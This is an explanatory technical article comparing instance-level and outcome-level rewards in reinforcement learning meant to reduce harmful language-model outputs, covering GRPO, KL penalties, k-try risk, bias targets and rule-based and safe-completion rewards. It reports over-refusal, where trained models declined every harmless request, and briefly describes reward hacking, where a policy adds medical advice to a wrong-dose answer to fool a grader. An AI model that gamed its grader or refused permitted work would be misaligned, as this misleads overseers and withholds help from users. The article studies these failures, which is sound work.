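# Instance-Level and Outcome-Level Rewards for Reducing Harmful Outputs of Language Models

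## What the two kinds of reward score

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers change a language model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. The model writes responses to a set of questions, a scoring program rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rated responses more likely. Developers use this method to make models more helpful or better at mathematics, and also to reduce harmful or wrong responses. To reduce those responses, they have to decide whether to score responses one at a time or many together.

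Suppose someone asks a model 1,000 times how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day. The model gives 999 safe answers and one with a dose that could damage the liver. An instance-level reward scores each answer separately, giving 999 high scores and one low one. An outcome-level reward gives a single score to all 1,000 answers. That score could be 0.999, the share of safe answers, or zero if the developer's standard allows no dangerous answers in a thousand. The instance-level scores identify the bad answer, while the outcome-level score measures how often bad answers occur, which no single instance-level score can do.

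The question is the *prompt* and each answer is a *response*. The *policy* is the model being trained. It assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and running it draws one response from that distribution. The *grader* scores responses and may be a reward model (a second network that has learned from people's judgements), a classifier or a set of rules. The *reward* is the number that training is meant to raise. The *harm rate* is the probability that a response drawn from the policy is harmful, and counting harmful responses in a sample gives only an estimate of it. If one of 1,000 independent draws is harmful, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 180.

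### One step of training

The common algorithms for this kind of training share a basic move, the policy-gradient step. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into two components: the direction in which to change the parameters so that a response becomes more likely, and a number for how good the response was. The policy writes a response y to a prompt x, the grader returns a reward r, the algorithm subtracts a baseline b, and the parameters θ move by

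Δθ = α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives to the response, ∇ log π(y | x) is the gradient of its logarithm with respect to θ, and α is the step size. The difference r − b is the *advantage*. The update makes the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The baseline matters a good deal when harm is rare. If a safe answer earns 1 and a harmful one 0, then without a baseline the harmful answer produces no step, because its reward multiplies the gradient by zero. Its probability falls only because the safe answers raise their own probabilities and the total must stay at 1. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful and the baseline is the average reward of 0.999, each safe answer has an advantage of 0.001 and the harmful one has −0.999, so the harmful answer has as much weight as all the safe ones combined. Subtracting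 a constant does not change the expected step. The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum, which equals the average of ∇ log π(y | x) over the policy's own responses, is zero. The baseline reduces the noise in the estimate, which Lambert notes is worst where most rewards are zeros and ones.

PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older standard algorithm, gets its baseline from an extra network that is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which doesn't need that network. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, uses their mean reward as the baseline and, in the original version, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Like PPO, it also limits how far one batch of responses can shift the policy. The mean includes each response's own reward, but Lambert shows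 that for instance-level rewards, leaving it out only multiplies every advantage by the same constant. When rewards depend on the other members of the group, however, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that subtracting the group mean changes the objective itself.

The *DeepSeekMath* experiments sampled 64 responses per question. If one of 64 paracetamol answers is harmful, the group mean is 0.984, and the advantage is −0.984 for the harmful answer and 0.016 for each safe one. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into about −7.9 and 0.13, so the harmful answer provides a strong training signal. Every token of a response receives the same advantage, so the update lowers the probability of the wrong dose and of the harmless opening sentence with equal weight. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy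 Optimization* (2026) states this property formally. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, though, about 94% of such groups contain only safe answers. All 64 rewards are then equal, all advantages are zero, and the grader's scores do not change the policy.

Over thousands of steps, the policy drifts toward whatever the grader scores highly, which may not be what the developer wanted. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) lists the usual results of unrestrained training: over-optimisation of the reward model, degenerate text, and mode collapse, in which the responses lose their variety. The usual remedy is a KL penalty. Developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, π_ref, and compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the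 two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy favours responses that were unlikely under the starting model. Training then maximises the reward minus a coefficient times this divergence. *DeepSeekMath* set the coefficient to 0.04 and put the term directly into the loss, whereas PPO usually subtracts it from the reward at each token. Lambert reports that the penalty has become less common as training has shifted to reasoning tasks, and that many code bases for these tasks turn it off.

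The KL penalty does very little to shield a rare harm from training. Of all the policies that never give the dangerous dose, the one closest to the starting model is the starting model with the dangerous answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to fill the gap; this is a special case of a result by Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. Its divergence from the starting model is −ln 0.999, or about 0.001. At a coefficient of 0.04 the penalty comes to 0.00004, against a gain of 0.001 in average reward. If training fails to remove the bad answer, the likelier reason is that the answer never turned up in a sample. (The penalty also blurs the distinction between the two kinds of reward a little. It depends on the policy's probabilities and not on the response alone, so a run that scores single responses and includes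 a KL penalty already has one outcome-level term.)

### Three pools of responses

An outcome-level reward needs a pool of responses to score, and the same policy can look quite different from one pool to the next.

The thousand paracetamol answers are repeated responses to one prompt, as are the responses in each GRPO group. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a given query produces a given behaviour the "elicitation probability". They find that many queries have a small but nonzero elicitation probability, including attempts at misuse that the model usually refuses.

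A developer can also pool responses across prompts, for example over a whole training set or test set. Safe RLHF, a method that trains for helpfulness under a limit on harm, does this. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the Safe RLHF constraint as a limit d on the average *cost* over prompts and responses, where cost is a grader's score for harmfulness. Such an average can hide how harm is distributed across prompts. For example, suppose one policy answers each of 1,000 prompts harmfully one time in 1,000, while another always answers one of those prompts harmfully and the other 999 safely. Both policies have an average harm rate of 1 in 1,000. Jones and colleagues use a measure that distinguishes them, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of one half, that share is zero for the first policy and 1 in 1,000 for the second.

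GRPO works poorly with both policies because the advantages are zero when all the rewards in a group are equal. This happens in most groups when the harm is evenly spread, since few contain a harmful response, and it happens in the bad prompt's group when the harm is concentrated, since every response there is harmful.

The largest pool consists of everything the model writes while it is in service. Its size now matters as well as its harm rate. Jones and colleagues define the aggregate risk over n queries as the probability that at least one of them produces the behaviour:

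1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. If every pᵢ is 0.001, the aggregate risk is 63% after 1,000 queries and above 99.99% after 10,000. If every pᵢ is one in a million, it reaches 63% after a million queries, which is not many for a widely used model: Jones and colleagues contrast evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployments that process billions a day. No training run can sample a pool of that size. A developer who wants to reward a low risk in deployment has to infer it from one of the smaller pools, and the inference can go wrong both because the sample is small and because real users send different prompts.

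### Other names, and the other "outcome reward"

"Instance-level reward" and "outcome-level reward" are not standard terms. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) uses "response-level" for a score on one whole response. Khalifa and colleagues distinguish "pointwise" from "distributional" constraints. In their example, 100% of a model's outputs must be about sports and 50% must mention a female character. The sports requirement is pointwise because it allows no exceptions, so one can check each output separately. The character requirement is distributional because no single output can meet or break it. By the same reasoning, "no harmful answers" is a pointwise demand and "harmful answers at a rate of 1 in 1,000" is a distributional one.

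*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) uses "set-level reward" for a score that all the responses in a set share, and applies its framework only to scores that cannot be reduced to a fixed reward for each response. *Set Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues) points out that a plain average can be reduced in this way, because training on the mean of individual scores amounts to training on the individual scores, but that no fixed score for one response can express a requirement such as a mix of answers. *Sample What You Say* (2026) uses the narrower term "group-scalar reward" for one score that every member of a group receives unchanged. It proves that GRPO gets no signal from such a reward, since subtracting the group mean leaves zero. Safety papers tend to write their outcome-level requirements as constraints. For example, *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning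 with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) distinguishes "expected" safety constraints, which limit the average cost, from "critical" ones, which apply to every response. Other work uses risk measures such as the average over the worst few per cent.

The word "outcome" also has an established meaning in training for mathematics and code, where an *outcome reward* grades the end result of one response and a *process reward* grades the reasoning steps that lead to it. *DeepSeekMath* describes both versions for GRPO. Under outcome supervision, the reward model gives one score at the end of each response, and every token receives the normalised score. Under process supervision, a reward model scores each step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that follow. *RAPID* (2025) is a typical case of outcome supervision, with a reward that arrives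 once the output is complete and may only record whether the final answer is correct. Both kinds of reward are instance-level, since each is computed from one response and its prompt rather than from a pool of responses. For example, a check on the final dose in one paracetamol answer is both an outcome reward and an instance-level reward. *Sample What You Say* also uses "outcome" for the result of a single response, so its "per-outcome credit" means that the responses in a group receive different advantages.

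### Three measures of comparison

*Sample efficiency* is the amount of harm reduction that a developer gets for a given number of responses written and graded. Outcome-level rewards start at a disadvantage because grading a thousand answers as one group yields only one reward, while grading them singly yields a thousand. Orney and colleagues note that a naive estimate of the training step for a set-level reward needs several complete sets for every prompt. They reuse responses across sets, so that eight responses make 70 different sets of four, although the sets still have to be graded. For rare harms, the disadvantage is smaller than a thousand to one, because most of the thousand single rewards are identical and carry almost no information.

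*Exposure to reward hacking* is how easily training can raise the score without reducing the harm. Any grader only approximates what the developer cares about. If a classifier gives high marks to medical answers that advise the reader to see a doctor, the policy may learn to add that advice to an answer that gives a wrong dose. An outcome-level reward built on the same classifier has the same weakness and can add others. For example, if training limits only the average harm score, very safe responses can offset unsafe ones, which the paper on rectified policy optimization calls "safety compensation".

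*Coverage* is the share of the relevant harms, prompts and rare responses on which training gives any signal. (Orney and colleagues use the word differently, in "pass@k coverage", which concerns problems that at least one of k attempts solves.) Training can miss a harm because the grader has no category for it or because no training prompt brings it out. A harm can also be too rare to sample, and then scoring many responses instead of one doesn't help, because neither kind of reward can penalize a response that the policy did not generate. When the harm rate is 1 in 1,000, about 6 in 100 groups of 64 responses contain a harmful one. When it is one in a million, about 6 in 100,000 do.

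## When scoring single responses is enough

A developer can usually choose between the two kinds of reward before training by writing the goal as a formula and checking how it depends on the policy's probabilities. An instance-level reward can exactly express the goal "Give a dangerous dose as rarely as possible", because each answer can be scored on its own and the goal depends only on the average score. The goal "Make half of all generated biographies about women" needs an outcome-level reward, because whether one more biography of a woman helps depends on how many the policy already writes.

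### The linearity test

Take one prompt, and write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives response y. A goal J assigns a number to the whole policy. J is linear in the policy's probabilities if every response has a fixed score g(y) such that

J(π) = Σ π(y) g(y)

for every policy π, with the sum running over all possible responses. The right-hand side is the average of g over the policy's own responses, which is the quantity that the policy-gradient step raises when g is the reward. If such a g exists, scoring responses one at a time loses nothing.

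There is only one candidate for g, because a policy that always gives the same response y has π(y) = 1 and zero for everything else, which reduces the formula to J = g(y). The score of a response must therefore equal the value of the goal for a policy that always gives that response. The developer can then check whether averaging these scores gives the right value for a policy that mixes responses. The harm rate passes this check because it is 1 for a policy that is always harmful, 0 for one that is always safe and 0.5 for one that is harmful half the time. The chance of at least one harmful response in two tries fails it, because this chance is also 1 and 0 for the first two policies but 0.75 instead of 0.5 for the third.

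Scoring single responses is enough for many safety goals. One is reducing average severity, where a fatal dose might score 10 and a mild error 1. Another is reducing average harm over many prompts, as long as the weight of each prompt doesn't depend on how the policy answers it.

A goal that fails the test may still not need an outcome-level reward. On a single prompt with harm rate p, the chance of at least one harmful response in two tries is 1 − (1 − p)², which rises whenever p rises. The policy with the lowest p is therefore also the best over two tries, and a fixed penalty for each harmful response favors that same policy. However, a fixed reward cannot make one particular mixture of responses better than every alternative. A mixture's average score cannot exceed the highest score in it, so a policy that always gives one top-scoring response does at least as well as any mixture.

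Khalifa and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write very positive text. In one comparison run, the reward for a text was its probability under the original model if a classifier rated it very positive, and zero otherwise. Such a reward usually has a single highest-scoring text. All 10,000 samples they drew from the trained model were the same sentence, which thanked readers for supporting journalism.

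### Credit that changes with the policy

Even a nonlinear goal gives each response a score at any one moment in training, provided that the goal changes smoothly with the policy's probabilities. By the chain rule, the gradient of J with respect to the model's parameters is

∇J = Σ c(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) c(y) ∇ log π(y), where c(y) = ∂J/∂π(y)

The second step uses the identity ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇ log π(y). The result is an average over the policy's own responses, with the same form as the ordinary policy-gradient step but with c(y) in place of the reward. So c(y) is the *credit* of response y, the rate at which the goal improves as y becomes more likely. For a linear goal, c(y) equals g(y) throughout training. For a nonlinear goal, c(y) depends on π, so the developer has to re-estimate it as the policy changes.

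Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, analyse a goal for which the credit is easy to write down. They want a model to solve maths problems correctly and in varied ways. In their simplified analysis, a group of responses earns its average correctness plus λ times the average dissimilarity between pairs of responses. Writing r(y) for correctness (1 or 0) and d(y, y′) for dissimilarity, the expected group reward is

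J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) + λ Σ Σ π(y) π(y′) d(y, y′)

The double sum multiplies two of the policy's probabilities together, which makes J quadratic. Its derivative is

c(y) = r(y) + 2λ Σ π(y′) d(y, y′)

with a factor of 2 because y can be either member of a pair.

Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, A and B, with a dissimilarity of 1, and λ is 0.2. If the policy gives A 90% of the time and B 10%, the credit is 1.04 for A and 1.36 for B, so training shifts probability toward B. At an even split, both have a credit of 1.2 and the shift stops. If the policy overshoots to 90% B, the credits swap. Fixed rewards could not bring the policy to an even split and keep it there, because equal scores would leave the split at 90–10 and a higher score for B would push the policy toward giving B every time.

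Rewarding variety can also encourage wrong answers. Under the same formula, a wrong answer that differs from both A and B receives a credit of 0.4 for being different and nothing else. Zhou and colleagues prove that the best policy gives no wrong answers if λ is below 1/(2D), where D is the largest possible dissimilarity. Their training method, EVOL-RL, uses a more elaborate reward, but it also performs worse when the novelty bonus is too large. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 500 competition problems. Its accuracy on those problems was 79.3% with no novelty bonus, 79.8% at the default strength and 36.4% at four times the default. On a harder test, the 2024 AIME competition, the default bonus raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 tries from 27.0% to 43.2%. These experiments measured correctness, not harm, but a developer who rewards varied responses to sensitive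 prompts should expect unusual harmful responses to receive some of that bonus too.

### No harmful response in k tries

A person who gets a refusal can send the same prompt again. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how repeated sampling affects the chance of a harmful response, using 313 harmful requests and no jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). When they took one response per request, always choosing the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 random samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. A fine-tuned model judged the responses, and some of those it flagged may have been safe. If it wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, it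 would mark 63% of requests as harmful even if every response were safe. Olmo-3-7B reached only 17.9% in the same test, so the judge's false-alarm rate was probably below one in 10,000, though it could differ between models.

For k independent responses, each harmful with probability p, the chance of at least one harm (the aggregate risk of Jones and colleagues) is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Its slope in p is

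k (1 − p)^(k−1)

In *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) derive the same expression for maths problems where the goal is at least one correct answer in k tries (pass@k). They point out that if each try succeeds with probability p, then (1 − p)^(k−1) is the probability that the other k − 1 tries all fail. For harm, this means that one harmful response changes the outcome only if the other k − 1 are safe.

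With a single prompt, the slope of the objective affects only the size of the training step. Davis and Recht (2025) note in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that, for one question, any increasing function of the success probability gives the same optimisation problem. Penalising each harmful response is therefore enough to prevent harm in k tries on one prompt.

With many prompts, the slope becomes a weight on each prompt, and the choice of goal starts to matter. The table gives these weights at four harm rates. Only the ratios within a row matter, because adjusting the step size can offset the overall scale.

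| What training reduces | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm rate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one harm in 8 tries | 7.5 | 3.8 | 0.06 | 0.0000008 |
| Chance that all 8 tries are harmful | 0.00000000000008 | 0.0000008 | 0.06 | 3.8 |
| Harm under GRPO, with very large groups | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Minus the logarithm of the safe share | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2 | 10 |

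Training to minimize the chance of at least one harmful response in eight tries gives a prompt with a 1% harm rate about 120 times the weight of a prompt with a 50% harm rate, so the worst prompts get the least weight. This weighting correctly reflects the eight-try risk. Someone who tries the 50% prompt eight times gets a harmful response 99.6% of the time, and cutting the harm rate to 40% only lowers that to 98.3%. Removing the harm from the 1% prompt lowers its eight-try risk from 7.7% to zero, about six times as large a reduction. But the 50% prompt's harm rate has to fall to 40% before it can reach zero, and this objective only weakly rewards that first reduction.

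A penalty on the chance that all eight responses are harmful has the opposite defect. That chance is p⁸, so the penalty falls almost entirely on prompts that nearly always produce harm. A policy that answered every prompt harmfully half the time would get a misleadingly low score of 0.4%.

A developer could end up with this penalty by accident. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a routine that converts rewards for individual responses into credits for at least one success in k tries. If the developer labels safe responses as successes, the routine trains the policy only to avoid having all k responses be harmful. To train against even one harmful response in k tries, the developer has to label harmful responses as successes and reverse the sign of the resulting credits.

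The last two rows of the table come from algorithms that look like plain instance-level training. Davis and Recht show that GRPO, because it divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, in effect maximises the arcsine of the square root of the success probability. For very large groups, its weight on a prompt is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is smallest at a harm rate of one half. For groups of 64, their formula gives a weight of about 6.7 at p = 0.01, instead of 10. A developer who wants to reduce the plain average harm rate should therefore leave out the division. The logarithm corresponds to a form of rejection sampling, in which the developer draws responses until a set number are safe and fine-tunes on those. It gives the worst prompts more weight without neglecting the others, but needs the most samples on those prompts.

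The developer can still score responses one at a time whenever the goal depends only on each prompt's harm rate. In the method of Thrampoulidis and colleagues, the developer estimates the success rate from the group of responses and multiplies the ordinary advantages by the slope of the goal at that rate. The group is needed only to set the prompt's weight.

### When the weights pull prompts apart

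Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain average. They argue that the choice makes no difference if the model is flexible enough and training reaches the true optimum, because every version is maximized by a success probability of 1 on every prompt. In practice, the model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a step that improves the answers to one prompt can worsen the answers to another.

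Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, show that training a model to succeed at least once in k tries can lower its success rate on a single try. For any one prompt, the gradients for the two goals point in the same direction. But the goals weight prompts differently, so the gradients averaged over all prompts can conflict if improving the heavily weighted prompts hurts performance on the rest. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for 500 steps to solve maths problems at least once in eight tries, and repeated the run five times. On held-out problems, success within eight tries rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while success on a single try fell from 70.1% to 67.7%.

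Barakat and colleagues tested small models on maths and code, and in this run they trained only a small set of added parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to safety training, though the mechanism could. Training a model to avoid any harmful response in eight tries gives most of the weight to prompts that are already nearly safe. If improving the responses to those prompts makes responses to the worst prompts more harmful, the average harm rate could rise even as the risk of at least one harmful response in eight tries falls.

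How much the choice of weights matters also depends on how much success rates vary between prompts, and for current models they vary a great deal. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results for AI agents on 507 business tasks with 20 attempts at each. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 86.79% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of completing a task on all 20 attempts averaged 22.00%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.31% of single attempts, and its estimated chance of succeeding on all 20 averaged 46.89%. If its success rate had been 58.31% on every task, that average would have been about 0.002%, so most of its successes must come from tasks that it almost never fails. Requiring no harm in k tries is like requiring success on all 20 attempts, with a safe response counted as a success, and a model's average success rate is a poor guide to whether it meets such a requirement.

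Measuring the k-try risk is easier than training on it. If C of N recorded responses to a prompt are harmful, the share of all possible sets of k that contain at least one harmful response is

1 − (N−C choose k) / (N choose k)

and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives this formula as the unbiased estimator for success in k attempts. With one harmful response in 64, the estimate for eight tries is 12.5%. With none it is zero, which doesn't show that the true risk is zero. For most purposes a developer can train with a fixed penalty for each harmful response, which treats all prompts alike, and use the k-try figure in testing.

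### A balance that no single response can have

Social bias is the clearest case in which scoring single responses is not enough. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia biographies and found that only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women. They wanted 50%, a target that can only be checked across many biographies. Rewarding biographies of women would push the share toward 100%, and rewarding all biographies equally would leave it unchanged.

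Their method first works out what the ideal policy would be and then trains a model to imitate it. Among all the policies that meet the target, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. They show that this policy is unique and that its probabilities are proportional to

P(x) = a(x) exp(λ φ(x))

where a(x) is the original model's probability for text x, φ(x) is 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 otherwise, and λ is a number that sets the strength of the correction. To find λ, they sample from the original model, weight each sample by exp(λφ(x)) and adjust λ until the weighted share reaches the target. To go from 7.4% to 50%, each biography of a woman has to count 12.5 times as much as any other (0.926/0.074), which makes λ about 2.53.

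P(x) is an *energy-based model*, which gives the relative weights of texts but no direct way to generate them. Khalifa and colleagues therefore train an ordinary language model to approximate it. They draw texts from a sampling model q, which starts as the original model, and raise the log-probability of each text in proportion to P(x)/q(x). At the start, this ratio is 12.5 for a biography of a woman and 1 for any other. Whenever the trained policy is closer to the target than q, it replaces q. If q ever matched the target, the ratio would be the same for every text, and training would no longer push the policy in either direction. As in the example of the two maths solutions, the credit for a response shrinks as the policy approaches the right mix.

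Training moved the model part of the way to its targets. The share of biographies about women rose from 7.4% to 35.6% in the paper's text, or 36.7% in its results table. In another run, Khalifa and colleagues set targets for four professions at once. Science rose from 1.5% to about 20% and art from about 10% to 31.6%, against targets of 40% each. Sports fell from 19.5% to 11.9% and business from 10.9% to 10.2%, against targets of 10% each. When the targets were 100% scientists and 50% women, the results were 74.7% and 28.8%. The ideal policy meets its targets almost exactly, so the shortfall comes mainly from the imitation step, which Khalifa and colleagues describe as the real computational difficulty.

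The policy given by the formula for P(x) also maximises an instance-level reward of 2.53 for each biography of a woman, minus the KL divergence from the original model. A fixed reward can therefore produce a 50–50 mix if the developer pairs it with a KL penalty, which is itself an outcome-level term. But the mix depends on the size of the reward. At the optimum, a reward of 2 would give 37% women and a reward of 3 would give 62%. With a reward of 1 and the KL coefficient of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, fewer than one biography in a billion would be about anyone other than a woman. The right reward also depends on the original model's share of biographies about women, so an error in measuring that 7.4% would shift the final mix.

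Unequal treatment is also sometimes visible only when comparing answers to different prompts, such as two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, proposes scoring such answers in pairs. The expected score for a pair depends on the product of the two answers' probabilities, so it is quadratic and fails the linearity test. A policy that refused every application would be perfectly consistent, so the proposal adds the consistency term to an ordinary objective for single responses rather than using it alone.

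### Sorting harms by the reward they need

The table below applies the test to five kinds of harm. Two entries use ideas explained in later sections. Scoring rules reward a model for stating its confidence accurately, and CVaR is the average over a specified fraction of responses, starting from the worst. CVaR fails the test because which responses count as the worst depends on the policy.

| Harm | Goal | Linear in the policy's probabilities? | Reward needed |
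|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content, such as instructions for making a weapon | Lowest harm rate | Yes | Instance-level: a fixed penalty for each harmful response |
| Wrong answers | Highest average accuracy | Yes | Instance-level: a fixed score for each answer, or a scoring rule if the answer states a confidence |
| Skewed treatment of groups | A set mix of responses, or equal treatment across matched prompts | No | Outcome-level, or for a set mix, an instance-level reward of the right size with a KL penalty |
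| Repeated attempts | Lowest chance of any harm in k tries | No, but on one prompt the best policy is the same as for the harm rate | Instance-level, with a weight for each prompt if the developer wants to favour some over others |
| Rare severe harm | Lowest average severity | Yes | Instance-level: a penalty in proportion to severity, if training can find the harmful responses |
| Rare severe harm | Lowest CVaR | No | Outcome-level |

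## Grading each response for harm and error

A developer can score each response on its own for forbidden content and wrong answers, but must still decide how to score refusals. If a harmful response scores 0 and every other response scores 1, a policy that refuses every request gets the maximum score. If refusals score too low, the policy gains by attempting answers that may be harmful or wrong.

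### Rules, a grader and fitted weights

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained chat models to refuse requests for certain erotic, hateful, criminal and self-harm content without refusing harmless requests that resemble them, such as a request to classify a hateful text. The usual method was to train a reward model on people's rankings of responses. Mu and colleagues found the rankings hard to control. For example, some annotators favoured responses about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not help people in other countries. Correcting such a preference often means collecting new rankings.

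Their alternative starts from written rules, which assign each request one of three response types: hard refusal, soft refusal, or compliance. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal also responds to the user's situation, for example with sympathy for someone who asks about methods of self-harm. The rules also list *propositions*, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as that it contains a short apology, criticises the user, or complies with at least part of the request.

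A second language model grades each response. It reads the prompt, the response and a proposition, and φ is its probability of answering "yes". Mu and colleagues chose narrow propositions because language models judged them more accurately than they applied a long set of rules to a response. Accuracy still depended heavily on the grader's size. On 518 responses that the researchers labelled by hand, the smallest of four graders was right 44% of the time, and the largest, which was about the size of GPT-4, was right 94% of the time.

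The total reward adds a weighted sum of these numbers to the score from an ordinary reward model, which had learned only from judgements of helpfulness:

R(total) = R(helpfulness) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

There are 18 to 23 terms in the sum, depending on the response type, and a few of them combine several propositions. To choose the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four responses of known quality to each prompt. For a request that called for a hard refusal, they generated one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the forbidden content. They then minimised a hinge loss, which for a better response a and a worse response b is

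max(0, 1 + R(b) − R(a))

The loss is zero once a leads b by at least 1. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 3 to instructions for burglary and 1 to a refusal. The loss is then 3, and it reaches zero only when the weighted propositions add at least 3 more to the refusal than to the instructions. Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. When Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand, the trained models generally refused harmless requests more often.

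The table compares three models that the research team trained with PPO. Team members produced the ratings in the first two columns without knowing which model wrote each response. The last column is an automated measure on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

| Reward | Responses rated safe | Harmless requests not refused | Safe responses to unsafe WildChat prompts |
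|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| Helpfulness and human safety rankings | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Helpfulness and rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The rule-based reward has the best F1 score, at 97.1 against 91.7 for the human rankings. F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so it gives needless refusals and unsafe responses equal weight. On the WildChat prompts, the model trained with rules gave unsafe responses 4% of the time, against 0.2% for the model trained on human rankings. The grader for this column used the same propositions as the training reward, but two other classifiers also found more unsafe responses from the rule-trained model, about four times as many. A developer who considers harm much worse than a needless refusal could reasonably prefer the human rankings.

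However, the first model that Mu and colleagues trained on the human rankings refused every harmless request in the evaluation. They had asked annotators for varied responses to each prompt, but only a third of the harmless prompts came with an example of a bad refusal. The reward model therefore gave needless refusals almost the same score as helpful answers, even though safety data made up only 1% of its training set. The researchers had to add bad refusals by hand before they could train the model in the table. The rule-based reward avoids this problem because it directly penalises each needless refusal the policy produces.

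The balance also depends on the training prompts. As Mu and colleagues raised the proportion of prompts that call for refusal, the model became safer but also refused more harmless requests. They scored each response as before, but refusal was the right response more often.

### From refusals to safe completions

In August 2025 OpenAI described a different reward, which it had used to train GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that training a model to refuse certain requests makes its safety depend too much on how the user words the request. They asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the same information about a circuit for igniting a pyrotechnic compound, once in neutral technical language and once in wording that sounded more suspicious. The model answered the first request in full and refused the second.

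The newer reward scores what the response contains. One reward model gives the response a safety score s, which is 1 if it follows OpenAI's rules, 0 for a severe or definite violation and something in between for a minor one. Another gives a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

r = h · s

A response can get a high helpfulness score h by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative. In the rule-based reward, high helpfulness can outweigh a safety penalty if the weights are too small. Multiplication prevents this for severe violations, which always score zero.

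Yuan and colleagues tested the new training on two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training: one was given safe-completion training and the other refusal training. Safe-completion training made the model safer on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. Safety on other requests stayed about the same, with a small decline on malicious requests for help with illegal activity. Outside reviewers rated 90% of responses safe after safe-completion training, compared with 87% after refusal training. Yuan and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and by 10 points on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence for the reward.

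The gain in helpfulness was larger. The reviewers found the safe-completion version's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other version's in 30%. Its responses to malicious requests were also rated more than one point higher by an automated grader on a four-point scale, but the scale rates a bare refusal lowest and safety advice higher, so some of this gain came from how the scale is defined.

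The remaining failures were also less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Unlike a reward that only records whether a response breaks the rules, a graded safety score creates an incentive for mild violations over severe ones.

Other developers have moved in a similar direction. Yuan and colleagues report that Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes a preference for responses that follow the rules and are more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026), which proposes a way to steer a model's responses without retraining it, describes a growing body of research on training models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. The OpenAI paper predates the company's 2026 models, so it can't show which reward OpenAI used for them.

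### A group of eight responses

The effect of each score on training depends on the other scores in its group. If GRPO samples eight responses to one prompt, and the grader scores one harmful response 0 and seven safe ones 1, the advantages are −0.875 for the harmful response and +0.125 for each safe one, before any division by the standard deviation. If all eight responses are safe, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal, as with the all-safe groups of 64 described earlier.

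Now suppose the prompt is a dual-use question and the reward is helpfulness times safety. The scores in this table are invented for illustration.

| Response | Number in group | h | s | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if only safety counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous details | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.34 | −0.875 |
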